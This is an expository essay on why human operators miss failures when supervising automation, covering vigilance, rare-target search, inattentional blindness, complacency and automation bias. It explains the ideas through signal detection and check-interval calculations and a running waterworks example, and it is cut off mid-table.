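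Pilots are also more likely to miss an event when they aren't expecting one. *Predicting the unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies of events such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events, though all were clearly visible. They missed 48% of the first surprises they met and 29% of later ones, when they knew something might happen.

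This difference came entirely from events outside the window, where misses fell from 50% to 23%. Pilots missed 41% of events on the instrument panel both times. Hooey and colleagues suggest that real flying had already taught pilots to expect trouble on the panel, so the first such event was less of a surprise. That is plausible, but it also means that a warning about possible trouble did not prevent pilots from missing four in ten events on the panel.

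### Demanding more evidence when trouble is rare

An operator can look in the right place and still decide that what they see isn't worth reporting. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this by having people search pictures for targets, taking as long as they liked over each one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Each picture stays visible until the searcher answers, so a signal vanishing during a lapse of attention can't explain the effect, though it can explain misses in Mackworth's clock test.

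Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter. Their sensitivity (d') differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Even so, almost any plausible correction would leave a large shift.

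Signal detection theory also shows how strict an operator should be when faults are rare. Suppose that a fault is present at a share p of all checks, and that one check yields evidence of strength x. The operator should report a fault if staying silent has the higher expected cost:

p × f₁(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × cost of a false alarm

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the two bell curves at x, which indicate how likely that evidence is with a fault and without one. Each cost is the extra cost of making that error instead of getting the answer right. Rearranging the formula, the operator should report a fault when f₁(x)/f₀(x) is greater than

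β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the curves have equal width and their peaks are d' apart, the natural logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) equals d' times the distance of x from the midpoint between the peaks. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from that same midpoint, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d'

For an operator with a d' of 2, this gives:

| Checks with a fault | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
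|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

In the second row, a strict operator following the best possible policy misses about nine of the ten faults in 1,000 checks and raises perhaps one false alarm. An operator with a c of 0 misses about two faults and raises about 157 false alarms. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the strict operator does far better, although never reporting a fault would be nearly as good.

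If a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the strict operator's errors do as much harm as about 894 false alarms, and the balanced operator's do as much as 314. The strict criterion, which was sensible for ordinary faults, is now almost three times as harmful as the balanced one. How lenient an operator should be depends on both how often faults occur and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a fault appears at one check in 100,000, a miss has to be about 100,000 times as harmful as a false alarm before c should return to 0.

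In one study, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the images over nine months, so that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

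The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy images in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that might be due to chance. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session. They also give a lower d' in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the session), so caution may not account for all the extra misses there. These estimates are rough because they pool different readers.

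If misses and false alarms were equally bad, then at a prevalence of 1% and a d' of 1.4, the best c would be above 3, and the radiologists would report almost nothing. They were far less strict than that, presumably because they regard a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

The two settings also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have made the radiologists try harder in the clinic, where they missed more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar effects among airport screeners and among drivers looking for road hazards.

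A newer explanation is that people get bored when targets are rare, and their minds drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the searches for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses of data from 60 people, Dewis and colleagues attributed most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, to mind wandering.

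Mind wandering is unlikely to explain the whole literature, because it lowers measured d', as the earlier examples showed, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity. Feedback may explain why their result differs from that of Dewis and colleagues. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people learn after every picture whether they were right, and Dewis and colleagues gave no such feedback. A stricter criterion may therefore matter more when feedback is constant, while mind wandering may matter more when feedback is scarce, as it is for most people supervising a machine.

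Some misses may not involve judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes evidence that, in some circumstances, searchers get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too soon. For moving displays, which are closer to monitoring, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rules out giving up the search too early as the explanation for misses.

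### Seeing only what the task calls for

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting basketball passes failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes two cases in which doctors looking for one condition missed something else. In one, researchers added a matchbox-sized gorilla to chest scans that radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, including many who had looked straight at it. In the other, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma.

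The ophthalmologist study is better evidence for missed failures than the more famous gorilla study, even though it had few participants. An ophthalmologist would want to find iron toxicity, but a gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist who ignores one is arguably doing the job well.

A related failure is change blindness, where people don't notice that something has changed. Movement normally draws the eye to a change as it happens. If the waterworks operator is looking elsewhere when the pump speed goes from 74% to 75%, they miss that movement and can later detect the change only by remembering the earlier number.

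Wickens and colleagues connect change blindness with two air disasters. In a crash in the Florida Everglades, the crew had unintentionally disconnected the autopilot and then missed a low-altitude alert. In 2006, two aircraft collided in mid-air over Brazil after one had stopped broadcasting its position. Wickens and colleagues also cite a study by Jones and Endsley, who found that most breakdowns of situation awareness in aviation happened at the first level, when people failed to notice something rather than misunderstood it.

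Modern cockpit displays can make both kinds of blindness more likely. A "highway in the sky" display shows the planned route as a path through the air, on a screen inside the cockpit. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 45% of unexpected events outside the window with this display and 22% without it. The attractive picture drew their eyes down, so they often weren't looking outside.

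A head-up display projects flight information onto the pilot's forward view, so the pilot's eyes are already pointed outside. Pilots missed 36% of outside events with the display and 27% without it. They may have been attending to the symbols and not to the runway behind them. However, the symbols may also have covered part of the view, which would make this a display problem and not a perceptual shortcut.

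Narrow instructions have a similar effect on AI models. Shin gave several models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and another dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly all cases when asked to report everything significant. Across seven models, the gap between the two instructions ranged from minimal to complete. The cause is probably different from the cause in people, since a language model has no gaze to misdirect, but a doctor who relies on the narrower report may never learn about the other finding.

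### Recognising the familiar pattern

People also save effort by recognising a situation as one they know. In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described this as a perceptual cycle. What a person sees activates a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema guides where they look and what they do next, and what they find either adjusts the schema or activates a different one. At the waterworks, an operator who has seen many late surges in demand may take a pump speed of 75% as a sign of another. They have read the right number correctly but see no reason to investigate.

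Errors in air traffic control instructions are a good test of this because some look exactly like normal instructions. In the studies pooled by Hooey and colleagues, pilots who received instructions only as text missed 54% of the impossible ones, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's current one. They missed 85% of those that were well formed but wrong in the circumstances, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway.

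When pilots also heard the instructions, they missed 44% of the impossible ones and 50% of the plausible ones. Changing how the message arrives can therefore disrupt the shortcut. Hooey and colleagues caution that the two kinds of error may also have differed in severity, and there was too little data to check.

Researchers have also used the perceptual cycle to explain accidents, including one in June 2018 involving a Watchkeeper, a British military drone, as it attempted to land at West Wales Airport. Two pilots were controlling it from a ground station, with three other people in the room. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues ask why the crew's decisions made sense to them at the time. They conclude that situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface design all mattered.

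Analysing misses in terms of schemas helps investigators avoid hindsight bias, but is weak evidence that schemas cause misses. Once investigators know what somebody did, they can nearly always describe a schema that would have led to it. The conclusions about roles, training and interfaces are also consistent with poor displays or poor management having caused the misses.

*Errors in visual search* found that "looked but failed to see" errors were almost completely random when the target was clearly visible, so someone who overlooks such a target once may well find it on another look. Misses of faint targets were more consistent. If familiar patterns were the main cause of these errors, the same person should tend to miss the same thing twice. However, these were laboratory searches, where people have few of the expectations that come with years in a job, so they don't show that an experienced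 operator would do better on a second glance.

### Waiting for whatever stands out

A monitor can wait for something to attract their attention instead of deciding where to look. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, found that this explains much of what Senders had attributed to expectation. They showed 33 students one-minute videos of six dials. In half the trials, the screen showed only a small circle around the point where the student was looking, so they could see just one dial at a time.

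The students detected 47% of the crossings with the full view and 31% with the restricted one, where they couldn't see the other dials. With the restricted view, they also almost stopped favouring the fast dials. Glances per second rose by 0.095 for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, compared with 0.47 with the full view. They had evidently been noticing fast pointers out of the corner of their eye.

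Expectation still had some influence, because the students' preference for fast dials grew over the minute in both conditions. It may influence experienced operators more. Senders trained his participants for more than 30 hours, whereas the dials in the later study changed places from one video to the next.

Reacting to movement works well for faults that cause quick, visible changes, but the pump speed at the waterworks rises too slowly for anyone to notice out of the corner of their eye. An alarm can make a slow change stand out, but only if a designer anticipated that change, so an operator who waits for alarms will miss every fault that doesn't have one.

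Highlighting likely problems brings a similar risk. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied military personnel searching sonar images of the seabed on which software had marked possible threats. They note from earlier research that a searcher may stop after finding the marked object, or assume that the software has marked every threat.

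In the experiment, 36 people stayed awake for more than 24 hours. As they grew more tired, their detection accuracy with the software's help remained stable, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This is some evidence that fatigue alone doesn't explain misses. But the only session without the software took place while people were still alert, so the experiment can't show whether their accuracy would have remained stable without the software's marks.

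### Are these habits faults?

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, because a person who thinks they have seen something very unlikely is usually mistaken. The same defence applies to the other shortcuts. An observer who tried to inspect all six dials equally would have missed more crossings, so it is unfair to blame people for looking selectively.

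The defence is right about blame, but shortcuts can still do harm. A habit can produce the fewest errors overall and still miss the failure that the operator is there to catch. People adjust their habits through experience, and an operator gets plenty of experience with false alarms and normal readings but may get none with a disaster. Both the SEEV model and the formula for β account for the harm of missing a disaster, but the operator has to learn about that harm through training or imagine it.

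The pilots' results also make it hard to treat shortcuts and poor displays as competing explanations for missed events. Pilots with the highway in the sky missed twice as many events outside the window as pilots without it, though both groups presumably had much the same habits. The display had changed the effect of those habits. In such a case, pilots miss an event because they take a shortcut, but they would often have caught it with a different display.

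It is less certain how much of this applies to people supervising automation, because most of the experiments didn't involve automation. The evidence on rare targets comes largely from experiments in which people had to give an answer for every still picture, whereas a control room operator can say nothing. The cockpit studies are closer to the operator's situation, and many of them tested a single pilot, which suits the case of someone working alone. But they all took place in simulators or test flights, and the pooled results don't separate pilots who were flying by hand from those who were supervising an autopilot. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include real accidents but couldn't calculate a miss rate, because the pilots eventually noticed the problem in nearly all the relevant reports.

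Laboratory experiments differ most from real monitoring in how often anything goes wrong. In the 2023 dial experiment, pointers crossed their limits between 52 and 78 times a minute, while a waterworks may go years without a serious leak. Caruso and colleagues found that people become less willing to report a target as targets get rarer, which suggests that laboratory figures understate the problem. But few of the studies they reviewed tested a prevalence below 1%, and many gave people feedback after every answer, which probably exaggerates the effect for anyone who works without feedback.

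## Why do people check reliable automation less often?

Raja Parasuraman, who ran the 1979 vigilance experiments with tones, later gave people a machine to do most of the watching. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The experiments measured how many of the machine's failures people caught and whether that depended on how reliable the machine had been.

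### The flight-simulation experiments

In the main experiment, participants had three tasks on one screen. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges whose pointers fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer moved away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

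For most malfunctions, a red warning light came on and a computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, the red light stayed off and a green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer showed the fault. The participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault disappeared.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail, for 24 participants. For some, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the others, the share alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the target and the fuel, because the gauges were automated. They also said the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any malfunctions it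 missed.

In the first block, the variable-reliability and constant-reliability groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught more of the automation's failures, and after the fourth block it caught over 80%. The constant-reliability group caught about a third. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but never reached the other group's level.

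Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. Someone whose automation changes every ten minutes does not form a settled view of it.

The number of failures can't explain the difference, because the variable group had an average of 4.5 to catch per block, halfway between the two constant conditions. Both groups had also detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand.

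The level of reliability, however, made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did about as badly as people whose automation missed two. This suggests that people check *consistent* automation less, whether or not it is reliable, but each subgroup had only about six people, too few to rule out a substantial effect of reliability.

In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. An earlier section proposed removing the other work to test whether workload causes a shortcut, and here the shortcut disappeared when that work was removed. These people could see the pointers and knew what to look for, but they missed failures when something else needed their attention.

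### What happens when failures are rarer

Even the better automation in these experiments failed every five minutes on average, far more often than would be acceptable in an autopilot. People might behave quite differently with a machine that hardly ever fails. Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1996 by having the automation fail just once in a session. People who also had to manage the target and the fuel were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored.

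In 2007, Bailey and Scerbo tested automation that caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of failures on a set of simulated aircraft displays. Participants flew by hand while monitoring the displays, in three sessions of about 100 minutes. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports that people with the more reliable systems detected fewer of the failures that the automation missed, and took longer to respond to them. Several hours of experience did not help. This study is better evidence for an effect of reliability than the 1992 comparison, and it tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment.

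By contrast, people check unreliable automation often. Wickens and colleagues had people operate simulated drones with an alarm that was only 60% reliable because it missed events. They looked at the task the alarm covered more than people who had no alarm did, took that attention away from their other tasks, and still did worse on the task the alarm covered.

People therefore adjust their checking to the machine they have. Onnasch and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is what an operator does while the alarm is silent, from compliance, which is how the operator responds when it sounds. Experience with the alarm can change both. Missed events should make people rely on it less, while false alarms should make them slower to respond to it. The waterworks operator who stops reading the pump speed is relying on a silent alarm, but may still respond immediately when it sounds.

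### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combined these findings into a model based on attention. The model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave things to a machine, which depends on the person's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes this readiness as a general tendency that resembles trust but is distinct from it.

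The readiness does no harm by itself. In the model, it leads people to shift their attention away from the automated task when other tasks compete for that attention, or when they are tired or poorly motivated. They may look at the raw information less often, or look without taking it in. Either way, they know less about the process than they should and miss a failure if one occurs.

When a person skips a check, usually no failure occurs. They have saved some effort with no bad consequence, so they become more likely to skip the next one. If they notice a failure, they go back to checking, at least for a while.

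The flight simulation illustrates how this loop can mislead someone. A missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, so the person got no feedback. Suppose someone's automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions and they noticed a third of the ones it missed. Over the first 100 minutes, they would have seen 140 red lights and about seven failures. They could reasonably conclude from that record that the automation was 95% reliable, because checking less had kept them from seeing the other failures, which were evidence that they should check more.

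An experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in 1997 suggests that the position of the gauges only partly explains why people miss failures. Earlier studies had put the gauges at the edge of the screen, away from the tasks that people did by hand. The researchers moved them to the centre and tested 12 people who were not pilots. Those with constant automation still missed many failures. However, a display with central gauges can still mislead people with a green light that says "OK".

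The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In one of the supporting studies, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. In another experiment, described by Gawron (2019) in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Riley gave pilots an automated aid they could switch on or off, and a third kept using it throughout a period when it was failing.

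It makes sense that ordinary practice with a reliable machine doesn't help, because checking turns out to be unnecessary almost every time. Practice that includes failures is different and belongs with the remedies.

Researchers disagree more about the role of task load. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency occurs only when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Young and Stanton proposed instead, in *Attention and automation*, that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when there is too little to do. On their theory, automation leaves the operator with less attention available when something goes wrong, even if no other task is competing for it.

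The 1993 experiments support the competition account, since people who only had to watch the gauges did very well. However, their sessions lasted half an hour and included a failure every few minutes. A night at the waterworks lasts much longer and has almost no failures. Detection could well fall there for the reasons that vigilance researchers study, even if nothing competes for the operator's attention. An operator with little work may also find something else to do, which would divide their attention.

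### When less checking is the better choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the experiments had not shown that people should have checked more, as the word "complacency" implies. Someone with three tasks cannot look at all of them at once, so even a perfect monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure comes and goes. A miss therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers first have to work out how often an ideal observer would check, as Senders did for his dials, and then compare that with how often people check. Someone who checks less often than the ideal is complacent, and someone who checks more often is too sceptical.

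A simple calculation gives one such standard. Suppose that each check costs k, in time and attention taken from other work, and that the operator checks once every T hours. Checking then costs k/T per hour. Failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each costs L for every hour that it goes undetected. A failure is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes unseen for T/2. The total cost per hour is

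k/T + λLT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the interval with the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−k/T² + λL/2 = 0, so T = √(2k/λL)

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the total comes to √(2kλL).

Suppose a check at the waterworks costs the equivalent of £1, an undetected fault costs £2,000 an hour, and the controller develops a fault once every 1,000 hours on average. The table compares this controller with one that is 100 times more reliable.

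| | Ordinary controller | 100 times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between faults | 1,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average time a fault goes unseen | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average loss per fault | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Total cost per hour | £2 | £0.20 |

With the better controller, the operator should check a tenth as often. Each fault then goes unseen for ten times as long and does ten times the damage, yet the total cost falls to a tenth. An operator could work an eight-hour night shift without checking once and still be following the best policy. After a fault, which happens about once in eleven years, an investigator would find that nobody had checked the pump for hours and might well report complacency.

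The calculation is only as good as its assumption that losses mount steadily. The leak at the waterworks, for example, does little harm for the first forty minutes. Suppose that a fault costs nothing if the operator finds it within D hours and costs M if they don't. Someone who checks at intervals of T, where T is longer than D, will find a share D/T of the faults in time. The total cost per hour is now

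k/T + λM(1 − D/T) = λM + (k − λMD)/T

If λMD is greater than k, the total falls as T gets shorter until T reaches D, and checking more often than that gains nothing. If λMD is less than k, the total is lowest when the operator never checks. The operator should therefore check either once every D hours or not at all, because the best interval doesn't follow a square root or lengthen gradually.

At £1 a check, looking every forty minutes costs £1.50 an hour. That is worth paying if a drained tank would cost more than £1,500 with the ordinary controller, or more than £150,000 with the one that is 100 times more reliable. If a drained tank would cost £1 million, the operator should look every forty minutes with either controller, so the greater reliability does not justify looking less often.

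*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a model of this kind for the flight simulation. The model assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The ten-second limit on each malfunction would produce this result. If one glance takes in all four gauges, a person needs 60 glances in a ten-minute block to be sure of catching every malfunction. That is 30 glances for each failure caught when the automation misses two malfunctions, and about nine when it misses seven. Anyone who thinks missing a failure is worse than making 30 glances should look every ten seconds in both conditions.

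When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than other participants. This supports the original claim that they monitored poorly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they grew used to the machine, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the data.

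Two of the original results are hard to explain if the participants were simply being rational. If the constant-reliability group had moved their attention to where it did more good, they should have done better with the target or the fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either task, so the other group seems to have caught far more failures without doing noticeably worse elsewhere. And when the automation stopped working altogether, with 16 uncorrected malfunctions in every block, the constant-reliability group only partly changed their habits, whereas rational people should have changed theirs quickly.

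Neither point is decisive. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest gain in the other tasks. It also did not measure how tired people were, so checking less may have saved effort without improving any score. The researchers had asked people to focus on the other two tasks, so people neglected the automated one partly because they were following instructions.

### Judging the person and the machine together

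Another reply to the charge of complacency is that passengers need the machine and its supervisor to catch faults between them, so the supervisor's own hit rate is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur. A machine that catches 87% of them leaves 130, and an alert supervisor who finds 70% of those lets 39 through. A machine that catches 99.7% leaves three, and a bored supervisor who finds only 20% of those lets through an average of 2.4. That is about one-sixteenth as many, even though the second supervisor finds a much smaller share of the faults the machine leaves.

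Those figures are invented, but real ones follow the same pattern. Wickens and Dixon combined 22 studies in 2007 and found that people and machines together performed steadily better as the machine's reliability increased. When reliability was below about 70%, plus or minus five percentage points, people did worse with the machine than without it.

Onnasch and colleagues tested this pattern with 65 students and an updated version of the same flight simulation. One group watched the gauges without help, while the others had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of malfunctions. Every group with an alarm did better on the gauges than the group without one, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. But compensating for the least reliable alarm took more attention, which hurt that group's performance on another task.

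These results make it hard to argue that reliable automation is a mistake just because people stop checking it. But they apply only to faults that the machine can detect at least some of the time. A joint score also counts all faults equally. If the few faults that a very reliable machine misses are the strange and dangerous ones, the average will look excellent even though the supervisor fails to catch the faults that nobody else can.

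### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The system through which American pilots report incidents defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Parasuraman and his colleagues inferred this state of mind from behaviour, by measuring the share of failures that people caught.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into things that researchers can measure. The reasoning becomes circular, because complacency is used to explain why the operator missed the leak, and the missed leak is the evidence that the operator was complacent. Such an account fits every accident equally well, and no observation could show it to be wrong.

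Accident investigation provides some support for this criticism. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the concept in safety investigations, reports a complaint that a widely used scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring complacency before anything goes wrong, instead of inferring it from the misses it is meant to explain. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman wrote a 20-statement questionnaire for this purpose, which includes a statement about whether cash machines save people time. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues split 40 students into two halves by their scores, and that the more complacent half did worse at monitoring an automated system.

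But the same students also did worse at tracking a target by hand, where they had no automation to be complacent about. Their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with a measure of how easily they got bored. The questionnaire may therefore measure general absent-mindedness rather than too much faith in machines.

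Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the broader criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation separately from performance, and can use these concepts to make falsifiable predictions. For instance, a person can have good situation awareness and still perform badly, so situation awareness is not just another name for performance. Two years later, Parasuraman and Manzey set three conditions for complacency. A person must be monitoring an automated system, they must be checking it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this must visibly affect the system's performance.

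This definition avoids circularity and includes the standard that Moray and Inagaki argued complacency needs. It also makes the term much harder to apply. Experimenters can calculate an optimal rate of checking for four gauges and a ten-second limit. But an accident investigator would have to know how often the equipment failed, how much time and attention each check would have taken, and how often the operator looked. Without those facts, "complacency" in an accident report means little more than that somebody missed something.

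Even the new definition of complacency describes behaviour without explaining it. The causes include competing tasks, a machine whose performance never varies, and missed failures that nobody hears about. Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents also looked at why pilots had failed to monitor. Gawron reports that the most common reason was distraction by other tasks, and that over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. Pilots supplied those accounts themselves, and people may find it easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted a machine too much. Still, the finding agrees with the experiments, in which monitoring got worse only when people had other work to do.

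### The price when automation fails

An operator who notices a failure then has to take over, and the out-of-the-loop problem described earlier makes that harder for people who have been watching instead of doing. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having a computer give people different amounts of help with decisions about driving routes. When the computer failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide what to do. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively receiving information instead of actively working with it, and found that those who kept some control over the decisions lost less understanding.

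Researchers now use the term "degree of automation" for how much a machine does. The degree depends on which stages of the work the machine performs (gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision or carrying it out) and how much of each stage it takes over. At the waterworks, a screen that highlights an odd pump speed has a low degree of automation, while a controller that changes the speed by itself has a high one.

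In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and others pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. According to the summary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people's workload fell and their routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, but their situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These drawbacks are supposed to appear mainly when a machine chooses or carries out actions rather than only providing information.

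Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have disputed how far this applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator did not show the predicted pattern. Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect used simple tasks and people with a few hours' training. Plant operators work in teams, follow written procedures and know the process well, and any of these might protect them. But simulator studies with professionals are usually small, so failing to find the trade-off in one does not establish that it is absent. The disagreement is especially relevant to people supervising automation alone, who may know the process well but have no team to help them.

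The 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had a large sample of 204 participants, but they were students. They had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in a simulation of air traffic control. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the pair would conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

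Students with the higher degree of automation resolved about as many of the conflicts that the automation missed as students with the lower degree, but took 12.1 seconds longer. At 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile minimum separation. Students with the lower degree also raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were readier to call a conflict. Whether the delay matters depends on how much time the process allows.

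Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation. Students missed fewer conflicts after their trust had risen, the opposite of what we would expect if misses came from too much trust. For each point that trust rose above a student's own average, on a scale of 1 to 10, the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed were about 1.4 times as high. The same group had found in an earlier study that rising trust made people slower, but they did not replicate that result here. Students whose trust rose may have learned what the automation could and couldn't do.

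The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each point that the student's workload rose above their average, and by about 1.4 for each point of fatigue. These are correlations, and a student struggling for some other reason might also have reported a heavier workload. But they fit overload and fatigue better than the idea that people miss failures because automation leaves them too little to do.

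## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

In the flight-simulation experiments, the automation failed by not reacting to a fault. Software that gives advice can also fail by giving the wrong advice. Suppose the waterworks installs a program that reads every sensor, announces faults and recommends responses. One night the pipe leaks and the program announces nothing. The operator does nothing either, although the pump speed has been climbing for half an hour. This is an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not point it out. On another night the pipe leaks again, but the program displays "worn pump" and recommends switching to the spare. The operator switches, although two flow meters show that less water is reaching the tank than leaving the pump. This is a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence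 against it.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka attributed both errors to automation bias. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. Here the rule would be something like "if anything were wrong, the computer would have flagged it".

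Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which includes an interview with Skitka, gives several reasons why people might adopt a rule of trusting the machine. They avoid mental effort when they can. They try less hard and feel less responsible when they share a job, even with a computer. They also tend to obey authority, and can see a computer as an authority if they think it is smarter than they are. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may also doubt their own reading of the situation.

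These reasons predict different behaviour. Someone who is saving effort won't look at the flow meters. Someone who defers to the computer, or doubts themselves, may look at the meters, see the conflict and side with the computer anyway.

### Students with and without an aid

People miss things without automation too, so counting the errors of people who have an aid can't show that the aid caused them. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared people with and without an aid in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details.

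Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

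There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
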